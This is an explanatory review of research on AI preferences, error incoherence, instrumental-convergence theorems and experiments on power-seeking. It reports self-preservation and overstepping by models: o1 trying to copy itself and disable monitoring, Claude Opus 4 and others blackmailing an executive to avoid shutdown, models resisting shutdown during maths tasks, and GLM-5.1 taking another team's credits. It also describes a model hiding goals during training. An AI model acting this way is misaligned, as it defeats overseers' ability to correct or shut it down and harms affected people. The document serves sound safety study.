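Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the utilities depended on superficial features of the questions. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the instructions, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and placed the questions after long software engineering logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same.

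A model's preferences can change with the task it is doing. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) tested how five models ranked 50 outcomes, both with no context and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings were similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The rate at which a model traded money for human lives typically varied across contexts by a factor of almost two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, in two when writing a video script, and in none in the other three contexts.

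Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the most sensitive to context, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, was the least sensitive. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but if capability made preferences more stable, we would expect the opposite. Trhlik and colleagues did not determine whether the context changes a model's preferences or only its prediction of what the user wants to read.

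For *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, which gave them 100 usable "ladders". They then had models choose between each version and each of the same 30 unrelated statements. A model that prefers version 5 to version 4 should choose version 5 over any given statement at least as often as it chooses version 4 over that statement. If it instead chooses version 4 over the statement and the statement over version 5, its preferences are circular.

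Asked to compare two versions directly, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time. But on average only 59.5% of their seven-step sequences against an outside statement never went down. Nor did the score rise steadily with size among three versions of GPT-5.4:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

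Letting these models reason before answering helped more than making them larger. Ministral 3B, a very small model, scored 58.2% without reasoning, about the same as the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

The test is strict because, with 20 attempts per comparison, a single stray answer can make a sequence fail. Even a model whose choices fit a Thurstonian model exactly would sometimes fail. The test is lenient in one respect, since a completely flat sequence passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, and its choices depended unusually little on which version it saw. Ajayi and colleagues add that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

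These results are compatible with those of *Utility Engineering*. Most of its 500 outcomes are very different from each other, and a model can consistently rank an asteroid impact below a free mug while ranking two versions of the same policy inconsistently. Larger models have become more consistent about large differences, but there is much weaker evidence that they have become more consistent about small differences or exact exchange rates between outcomes.

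### Do the preferences predict what models do?

An agent that maximises expected utility acts on its preferences as well as stating them. Mazeika and colleagues began to test this with open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, but these answers are still stated preferences and don't show whether the models would act on them.

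Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for an outcome they preferred. They first fitted utilities for seven models, which predicted choices not used in the fitting with 94.4% accuracy. Then they asked the models to write competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

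Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since they produced the winning entry 76.8% of the time when told how important it was to perform well. The prize did affect their work when the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful. They then did worse than when there was no sponsor, and won only 40.5% of the time.

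A defender of *Utility Engineering* could answer that developers train models to do good work regardless of who benefits, so essay quality is a poor measure of their preferences. Zhou and Ackerman themselves cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. There is also a mismatch between preferences and behavior in games, where the choices are closer to the original questions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to models' answers to predict their choices in the last round of several games, when they had no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model ended up with.

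If the trend in *Utility Engineering* continues, a utility function will fit future models' answers to such questions even better. A better fit alone would give us little reason to expect those models to pursue the outcomes they rank highest, since the models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment did not, even though utility functions already fit their answers very well. The trend also comes from models with overlapping training data, so it supports a claim about what current methods tend to produce, not about every capable system.

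### Errors that differ from one attempt to the next

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied what models' failures look like. A model that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, whereas a "hot mess" fails in a different way each time. To tell these apart, they used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how widely individual results scatter around that average. Error incoherence is variance divided by total error, which is squared bias plus variance. If squared bias is 0.04 and variance is 0.12, the total error is 0.16 and error incoherence is 0.12/0.16 = 0.75, so three quarters of the error comes from inconsistency.

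Error incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while total error falls. Suppose a better model has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09. Both are smaller than before, and total error has fallen to 0.10, but error incoherence has risen to 0.90. The effect is clearest on a single pass-or-fail test. A model that passes on a share p of its attempts has a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, so its error incoherence equals p, its pass rate, and can rise only if the model passes more often.

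The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. They gave the models multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about AI safety. They generally collected at least 30 attempts per question.

**Reasoning length.** On every task, error incoherence was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models usually reason for longer on hard questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. On both GPQA and SWE-bench, the longer half of the attempts had much higher error incoherence than the shorter half but about the same success rate, so difficulty and pass rates don't fully explain the result. This doesn't show that long reasoning causes error incoherence. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly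 reduced it for every model except Sonnet 4. Models may instead reason for longer on attempts where they have already gone wrong.

Models' errors were more scattered on harder questions. This evidence is less direct, because the researchers mostly judged a question's difficulty by the length of the model's reasoning. Accuracy did fall as reasoning grew longer, which gives that measure some support.

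**Model size.** The results for size are mixed. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, error incoherence fell with size on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the researchers describe this last trend as noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Error incoherence rose with size in these networks because their bias fell much faster than their variance.

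Averaging several attempts reduces the variance. In the first example, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 0.12 to 0.03 and leave the squared bias at 0.04, so error incoherence would drop from 0.75 to 0.43. The researchers confirmed the pattern with o4-mini on GPQA, but they point out that an agent acting in the world often can't go back and try again.

### The dispute over "incoherence"

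The first version of the paper called its measure "incoherence", as the abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* in the ICLR conference programme still does. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM objected that this technical meaning has little to do with the ordinary one, and that the paper and its publicity switched between the two. In ordinary English, a coherent agent is one whose actions fit together in pursuit of its goals. By the paper's definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost entirely incoherent, though it hardly ever goes wrong, and RobertM saw no reason to find such a model reassuring. He also noted that in most of the experiments larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones. A second critique, *another short critique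 of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argued that the experiments do not settle the paper's conclusion even if one accepts its definition.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, conceded that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy and revised it. He accepted the example of the broken model but defended the measure, because he wanted to know how a very capable model will still fail. If its remaining errors are mostly variance, the model may still do harm, but its copies will not all pursue the same wrong goal, and no single copy will pursue one consistently from day to day. He added that developers work hard to reduce total error but put no comparable effort into changing how much of it is variance. On size, he replied that two of the three settings in the paper showed a clear link between intelligence and incoherence. However, one of those two is a survey in which people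 ranked animals, organisations and AI models by how intelligent and how coherent they seemed, so it did not measure errors.

The critics are right about the word "incoherence", and the revised paper defines its measure as "error-incoherence", although it still uses the shorter term in places. Some critics also doubted the forecast, arguing that companies are trying to build systems that carry out long projects, and that a system that can do so must be coherent in the ordinary sense, however its occasional failures are distributed. Sohl-Dickstein replied that measured trends have often held from small models up to very large ones, and that he trusts them more than thought experiments. That is a reasonable argument for the link with reasoning length, which appeared in every setting, but it gives much less support to any forecast based on model size.

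In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues predict that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals the AI wasn't trained to pursue. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. Sohl-Dickstein maintained that if a model were secretly pursuing its own goal, this would show up in the measurements as bias. That would happen only on tasks where the goal changed the model's answers, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method reveals little about hidden objectives.

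The prediction also does not cover goals that developers train into a model by mistake. In these experiments the target was a correct answer or a passed test, so there was little room for that kind of mistake. Where developers reward the wrong thing, Hägele and colleagues expect the opposite pattern. As models improve, their random errors and their departures from the training target should both shrink towards zero, leaving models that consistently pursue the wrong target.

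## Must agents with different goals seek power and survival?

A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't fetch anything once it is off. A robot that makes paperclips has the same reason, and so does one that calculates digits of π. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued more generally that agents with many different final goals (the things they want for their own sake) have reason to pursue the same means. This claim is known as the *instrumental convergence* thesis.

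Bostrom listed five such means: survival, keeping one's current final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Keeping one's goals is on the list because a paperclip maker that lets someone reprogram it to destroy paperclips will probably leave the world with fewer of them. Later writers often group these means as forms of power.

Bostrom combined this thesis with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Together, they suggest that we might be able to predict how a superintelligent machine will pursue its goal without knowing what the goal is. Even a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of π would often have reason to gather as many physical resources as possible and remove potential threats, and humans could be both a resource and a threat. Bostrom tentatively concluded that the default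 outcome of creating such a machine is an existential catastrophe.

Critics have called the argument a projection of human ambition onto machines. Joe Carlsmith replies in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that the argument relies on power being useful for pursuing objectives, not on any resemblance to humans.

Not every agent must seek power and survival. An agent whose only goal is to shut down has no reason to survive. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives another counterexample, an agent that wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Improving its mind or hoarding resources would only delay the delivery. But Bostrom wrote of "a wide range" of goals, not all goals, so the dispute is about whether agents typically seek power and survival.

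### From useful means to actual pursuit

Bostrom writes that attaining these means "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many goals and situations, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates these two claims, calling the first *Goal Realization* and the second *Goal Pursuit*.

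Someone can accept Goal Realization and reject Goal Pursuit. Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad says he could use the money in a bank but wouldn't rob it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. What an agent pursues depends on the costs, the risks and everything else it wants.

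Some people have replied to Gallow that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources and technology with such small drawbacks that it would usually do so. He answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small is making an assumption about the agent's desires, which the argument was supposed to avoid. The reply to Gallow works better for an agent with a single goal that it can always satisfy a little more, such as making paperclips, because that agent has a use for almost any resource.

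An argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these means so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this claim *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*. An agent can pursue such means without going that far. Most people, for example, pursue some money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

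### A theorem about optimal policies

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known mathematical argument for the thesis. The agent in the paper moves between a finite number of states, always knows which state it is in, and receives a reward that depends only on the state. It follows an *optimal policy*, one that earns at least as much reward as any other. The paper's main result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise average reward over an endless future, so only the states they end up in matter. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave.

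Suppose an agent has two actions. One shuts it down at once, and the other lets it go to any of nine end states and stay there forever. If each of the ten end states, including shutdown, gets an independent random reward from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest reward. Staying on is therefore optimal in nine tenths of the draws.

The proof rearranges rewards and does not need random draws. Suppose a reward function gives 10 to shutdown and 1 to 9 to the other end states, so that shutdown is optimal. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one particular other state makes staying on optimal. Swapping them back recovers the original function, so each function that makes shutdown optimal has its own partner that makes staying on optimal. Shutdown is therefore never optimal for a majority of these rearrangements. There are 3,628,800 ways to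 assign the ten rewards to the ten end states, and shutdown has the highest reward in only 362,880 of them.

The argument requires a symmetry in the environment, meaning that the options available after staying on must include a copy of those available after shutdown, with the states relabelled. "Most reward functions" here means that, among the rearrangements of any reward function, at least as many favour staying on as favour shutdown. This count weights every rearrangement equally, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some than others.

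Power here means the ability to achieve a range of goals. Roughly, an agent's power in a state is the best reward it could obtain from then on, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently off averages 1/2, while an agent that can choose between two states and stay there averages 2/3, because it can pick the better one. Staying on therefore counts as seeking power, even if the agent then remains in a single state forever.

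This definition does not mention money, weapons or other people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they do not prove it. Their result also requires a patient agent. If an agent cares only about its next reward, it compares only the two states that its two actions lead to next, and either state is equally likely to have the higher reward, however many options lie beyond it.

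### Nine ways to be switched off

Suppose the agent is a robot that can choose which of nine bays to park in before it shuts down. If we count being off in each bay as a separate end state, there are eighteen end states, and the robot is on in nine of them. The share of reward draws that favour staying on then falls from nine tenths to one half. In general, if k end states involve shutdown and m do not, the share is m/(k + m), so with 81 shutdown states and the same nine others it would be one tenth. The share falls only because we have described shutdown in more detail, and the off switch works as it did before.

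Thorstad turns this into an objection. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move around this network but never leave it. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Perhaps agents would go, in which case engineers have an easy way to make them safe. Or perhaps a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer, but if it is right, the number of end states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the original argument for shutdown avoidance loses its force too.

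A defender can reply that people mostly give machines goals about the outside world. If a robot's goal is to deliver coffee, it doesn't matter which bay the robot ends up in, and the robot can do much more to affect the delivery while it is on. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about goals that is not part of the theorem.

Turner gave a similar reply when a commenter asked him about an environment that contains a complete log of the agent's actions. In that environment, every sequence of actions leads to a different state, so independent random rewards for those states no longer favour avoiding shutdown. Turner agreed but expected the goals people give AI systems to have more structure than random preferences over logs. Utility functions over whole histories, like the twitching robot's, raise the same problem.

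A better reply to Dreamland relies less on the number of end states. An agent that stays on can often shut itself down later, so staying on keeps that option too. With one way of being off and nine ways of being on, the agent strictly prefers to stay on for nine out of ten randomly drawn goals and is indifferent for the other one. If it breaks ties at random, it stays on 95% of the time. If it can shut down in any of nine parking bays, the figure is 75%. With 81 bays it is 55%, and it never falls below half. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) bases a general defence of the thesis on comparisons of this kind. The reply fails if the agent cares about *when* it shuts down, or if it will not get another chance to shut down.

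### Agents that are not optimal

Trained agents are rarely optimal in complicated environments, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition, *retargetability*. It applies to ways of making decisions that have adjustable settings, such as a reward function. If each setting that leads to shutdown has n different rearrangements that lead to some other outcome, and no two of these settings share any of those rearrangements, then at least n times as many settings lead to other outcomes as lead to shutdown. In the example with ten end states, we can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for any of the other nine, so n = 9.

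This covers agents that maximise reward, agents that learn by trial and error which action yields the most reward, and even agents that ignore rewards and choose an outcome at random. An agent that picks one of the ten end states at random stays on nine times out of ten without wanting anything. "Tend to seek power" therefore describes the outcomes these decision-makers reach, and we can't infer a motive from it.

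Whether most settings favour survival also depends on what the settings reward. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player starts at the top of a ladder and has five possible actions. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down at once. If the settings are rewards for the first action, those that favour one of the four fatal actions outnumber those that favour climbing down by four to one. If the settings are rewards for what is on the screen much later, most of them favour survival, because a living player can reach many more screens. Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent less worrying, but also less useful, if it can be retargeted only from one action to another.

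Turner and Tadepalli also speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, since a method is useful if developers can train agents for many tasks with it. The learning algorithm DQN explores so poorly that it never leaves the first room of the game, so no reward function of the kind they consider can direct it to a goal outside. Go-Explore explores much more of the game and can probably learn many different goals. If this pattern is general, more advanced training would produce power-seeking agents for most reward functions. But developers could also use the same flexibility to train an agent that accepts shutdown, and the theorem does not determine which rewards they will choose.

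Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, answer the complaint that the earlier theorems ignore training altogether. They define the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every goal consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns one of these goals. They then prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it has the choice. Their model still treats training as a filter that removes the goals that don't fit, and a real training method might strongly favour some of the remaining goals over others.

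Turner later concluded that he had been wrong to focus on optimal policies and that this mistake had made his work much less useful. He had defended them as a simplified first step, like a physicist's frictionless plane. His critic replied that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and would resemble a cheat sheet more than a skill. The critic added that the goals an agent learns may be very different from its reward function. For example, training might easily produce agents that follow rules and rarely produce agents that plan for distant outcomes. Turner came to agree about optimal policies, but he still thinks the theorems are informative about goals that an agent represents internally and plans for. By 2022 he was also arguing that reward shapes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the trained agent will pursue reward in new situations,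 as a footnote in his paper with Tadepalli explains.

### What random desires favour

Gallow tests the thesis without rewards or training. He grants Bostrom that we should treat the desires of a superintelligent agent, called Sia, as random, and asks which choices those desires would make rational. He assigns each *world*, a complete way things could turn out, a number for how well it satisfies her desires. He assumes that every world's number has the same average, that it is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as the same distance below it, and that knowing one world's number doesn't help us predict another's.

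Gallow's worlds also include what Sia does along the way. This allows for the possibility that a machine that loves calculating π would hate interrupting its work to conquer the Earth.

If Sia makes a single decision between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. With n options, she has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given one, or 12.5% when n is four. But Gallow finds three biases in her choices when she has more than two options or makes a series of decisions.

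**Leaving less to chance.** Suppose Sia has three options. Two have certain outcomes, and the third is a coin flip between two other worlds. The coin flip's value is the average of two random numbers, so it varies less than either number and is less likely to be the highest of the three. If desires follow a bell curve, Sia chooses the coin flip about 30% of the time and each of the certain options about 35% of the time.

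Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between A and B, or change her desires so that she will choose A. There are three possible worlds, and keeping her desires lets her choose between two of them. If the value she places on each world is drawn independently at random from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two thirds of the time. Other decisions can favor changing them, but Gallow expects a bias toward keeping them to be common.

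**Having more choices later.** Each day, Sia can take that day's prize and end the game, or wait for the next prize. If there are ten prizes and she cares only about getting the best one, she waits on the first day nine times out of ten, because the first prize has a one in ten chance of being the best. The shutdown example uses the same arithmetic.

Only the bias towards keeping desires matches an item on Bostrom's list. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources. Greater intelligence and new technology might even leave more to chance, since Sia cannot easily predict their effects.

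He also shows that a bias towards more choices is not a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing gives her more possible future choices, so she is more likely to play if her desires are random. Killing everyone might not increase her choices, because other people often force an agent to make decisions.

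The best response to Gallow is that the random desires he gives Sia are very strange. How much she likes a world with a million paperclips doesn't predict how much she likes an otherwise identical world with a million and one. Someone who wants paperclips, knowledge or happy people ranks similar worlds similarly, and such a goal makes all-purpose resources more useful. But anyone who gives this response is now assuming something about the agent's goals. Gallow concludes that we need empirical research into what AI systems are likely to want, and whether they will have desires at all.

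### Tarsney's defence

Gallow warns that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power is the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then having it is useful in the same trivial way as having free birthday candles.

Tarsney tries to define power without referring to what the agent wants. In a given situation, each strategy the agent could follow leads to a lottery over final outcomes, and a wider set of lotteries means more power. The simplest case is *inclusion*, where one situation offers every lottery that another does and at least one more.

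Tarsney then considers an agent that maximises expected utility and has a random utility function. His assumptions, which are weaker than Gallow's, are that no outcome is favoured in advance, every utility function is possible, and the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. Such an agent is more likely to choose the larger set than the smaller one. It is practically certain to do so if the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent can always shift a little probability from any outcome to any other.

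These results are close to the definitions, as Tarsney admits, but he argues that they are not trivial. An agent that benefits from a larger set may pay for it. If the set extends the smaller one in every direction, any such agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. The definitions also give some support to several items on Bostrom's list, though Tarsney has to idealise in each case. Here are his conclusions next to Gallow's:

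| Means | Gallow | Tarsney |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | No general bias | Favoured, if a surviving agent could get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing |
| Keeping current goals | Favoured in many decisions | Assumes that goals stay fixed |
| Greater intelligence | No general bias | Favoured when it provides free information, since the agent can always ignore the information |
| Resources | No general bias | Some support, if they help the agent achieve any end |

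They disagree about survival largely because they differ on what counts as an outcome. If Sia cares whether she is alive, then living and doing nothing is a different outcome from being dead, so the larger set of outcomes no longer contains the smaller one.

Tarsney also proves that his approach cannot rank every pair of situations. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one of them, which leaves a 1/3 chance of each of the others. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is easy to please, with utility 1 for three outcomes and 0 for the fourth, gets an expected utility of 1 from ruling out the bad outcome and 5/6 from raising a good one. An agent that is hard to please, with utility 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, gets 1/3 from ruling one out and 1/2 from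 raising its favourite. We have to know something about how a random agent's goals came about to know which kind of power it is likely to prefer.

Most real choices involve trade-offs of this kind, so Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence may predict little about an agent in a complicated world full of rivals. Near-absolute power is an exception. An agent with *absolute power* could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no other situation could be better for it, whatever it wants, and easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents no longer disagree. Expected utility changes smoothly with the available probabilities, so an agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty would do nearly as well.

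In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that the theorems establish a tendency to keep options open or avoid shutdown, but the papers proving them then move to claims about the permanent disempowerment of humanity without enough argument. He calls this *premise shifting*. Someone who wants to keep their options open usually stops well short of world domination. The best reply is that the step from keeping options open to taking control would be much shorter for a superhuman agent with a good chance of near-absolute power.

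Whether it took the step would still depend on its alternatives. An agent that is already doing well has little reason to risk the attempt. Suppose near-absolute power is worth 0.98 to an agent and a failed attempt is worth 0. If its ordinary prospects are worth 0.4, it will make the attempt when the chance of success is above about 41%. If they are worth 0.9, the chance must be above about 92%.

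One agent's power does not always come at another's expense. In Tarsney's example, some friends ordering a pizza are all so meek that they would go along with anyone's suggestion. By his definition, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. He thinks power becomes at least partly competitive once agents want different things and will not defer to each other, but he leaves the mathematics to future work.

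All of this assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and Tarsney doubts the arguments that every capable agent must do so. He also considers that an agent might simply dislike seeking power. He suggests that if we know nothing about its preferences, we should think it equally likely to enjoy seeking power. Agents would then still tend to seek power, but we could no longer be certain that any particular agent will.

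### Goals do not come out of a hat

People will design and train future AI systems, so their goals will not be random. Thorstad argues that counting the possible rearrangements of an agent's values is therefore a poor way to predict how that agent will behave. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those values were swapped, he would rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options raises the share of rearrangements that favour a crime from one half to three quarters, but he is no more likely to commit one, because his upbringing and capacity for moral learning make those rearrangements irrelevant.

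Thorstad also describes the theorems as *designer-neutral*. They assume almost nothing about the people who build the agent, but we want to know what will happen given those people's choices. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They accepted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but thought it might be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorems then give a reason not to rely on luck when choosing a reward function, but the claim that designers will fail needs separate evidence.

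*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) replies more directly that training may favour the wrong goals. Suppose a model acquires an ambitious goal that its developers did not intend. If it expects them to penalise bad behaviour, it will behave well during training, and the high rewards it gets will reinforce that goal. After deployment, the model detects that its situation has changed and seeks power more openly. On this account, training makes goals that lead to power-seeking more common than they would be if goals were drawn at random. The argument assumes that the model acquires such a goal and understands its situation before training removes the goal.

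Thorstad doubts that capable models would go so badly wrong. He thinks many arguments about power-seeking describe a *wise fool*, an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but unable to recognise or respond to the reasons against doing so. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a machine that gives everyone tumours because human trials are the fastest way to cure cancer. When Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and aimed only to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to infect anyone. He adds that well-known cases of models learning the wrong goal, such as an agent that collected keys instead of opening chests, mostly involve very simple systems. He expects broader training to make such errors rarer.

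The standard answer, from the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent can understand a moral reason without acting on it. GPT-4o's refusal is also only a statement about what it would do, and in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, models did not work harder for outcomes they said they preferred. Thorstad accepts that a capable agent might understand why disempowering humanity is wrong and not be motivated by that, but he wants an argument that this is likely.

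Experiments on how models respond to shutdown can provide some of the missing evidence. Carlsmith expects systems that plan strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives to show, by default, some tendency to seek power. But he also points out that evolution often selected humans for seeking power, without any effort to prevent it, while developers can try to prevent it in training. He allows that preventing it may turn out not to be very hard.

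## Do today's AI models seek power or survival?

A language model might resist shutdown for reasons that have little to do with Bostrom's thesis. It could be imitating stories about rogue computers, obeying an instruction to finish its work at any cost, or treating the shutdown message as part of a puzzle. Because the thesis is about means that serve many different goals, good evidence for it would have these features:

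- Models with several different goals show the behaviour.
- They show it because it helps with the goal, and mostly stop when it no longer helps.
- Nobody has instructed them to do it, given them a role that calls for it, or trained them to do it.

Some of the best-known early results lack the last feature. In December 2024, Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and let it find messages suggesting that another model would soon replace it. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that o1 tried to copy itself in about 2% of tests and to disable its monitoring in about 5%. Without the strong wording, it tried to disable its monitoring in less than 1%. Apollo said it was testing what the model could do, not what it was inclined to do.

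In June 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers ordinary business tasks and access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down that day and was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers had deliberately removed the less harmful options. Anthropic later came to believe that the behaviour originated in internet text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If that is right, the models may have been repeating a familiar story rather than reasoning that survival was useful.

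Imitation might also explain why some models protect other models. University of California researchers who observed this behavior suggested that models might have learned it from human data, since people protect loved ones and even strangers (Fortune, 2026). Keeping another model running does not obviously help a model with its own task.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an independent lab, gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time, according to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown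 problem* (2026).

An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of shutdown resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time when the instruction took priority over all others. Chin instead reports a rate of about 90% for Grok 4 under a strengthened instruction. Palisade varied both the wording of the instruction and its place in the prompt, which may explain the difference.

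Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated an earlier version of this test in July 2025, in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as complying only if it asked for the next problem immediately after the warning, so even saving its work first counted as a failure. It complied in 7% of 1,000 attempts. When they told it in advance that it might have to shut down and must allow this, it complied in 84%. When they also made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths, it complied every time, even if they added that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. The same instructions eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, but the experiment did not include Grok 4.

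The model's written reasoning supports the explanation that it was unsure which instruction took priority. In 89% of the attempts where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance notice, that reasoning included doubt about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

These results are strong evidence that the models don't value survival for its own sake. They are weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, which only requires survival to be useful for something else. In another version, the shutdown request came after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time, as would an agent that wanted to stay on only to finish its maths.

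Commenters on the post made a similar point. One argued that the models had recognised that avoiding shutdown was useful but gave priority to explicit instructions. A member of the team replied by distinguishing narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow form, a model resists a shutdown because it would interrupt its current task. In the general form, training has left the model inclined to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. He thought the narrow form and instruction-following were enough to explain the results.

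### Forbidden shortcuts in office work

In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko tried to avoid both ambiguous instructions and role-play. They built seven simulated workplace tasks, such as fixing a budget shortfall or finishing an analysis before the machine it runs on shuts down. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits without approval or tampering with a shutdown control. The prompt did not mention the shortcut. Ten models attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 attempts.

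The models took the shortcut in 86 attempts, or 5.1%. The rate depended heavily on the conditions:

| Condition | Attempts with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| Same, but the task is critical | 1.9% |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |

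The last two rows differ only in whether the shortcut helps, so they are good evidence that models take it because it is useful. But these models had permission to take it. The blocked route gives the clearest evidence that models break rules to reach a goal. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used other models to review the logs, 83 of the 86 cases looked like attempts to complete the task, and in 74 of those the model had tried the official route first.

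The models responded differently to the blocked route. In one pair of attempts at the budget task, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 were both 500 credits short after trying the official steps. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

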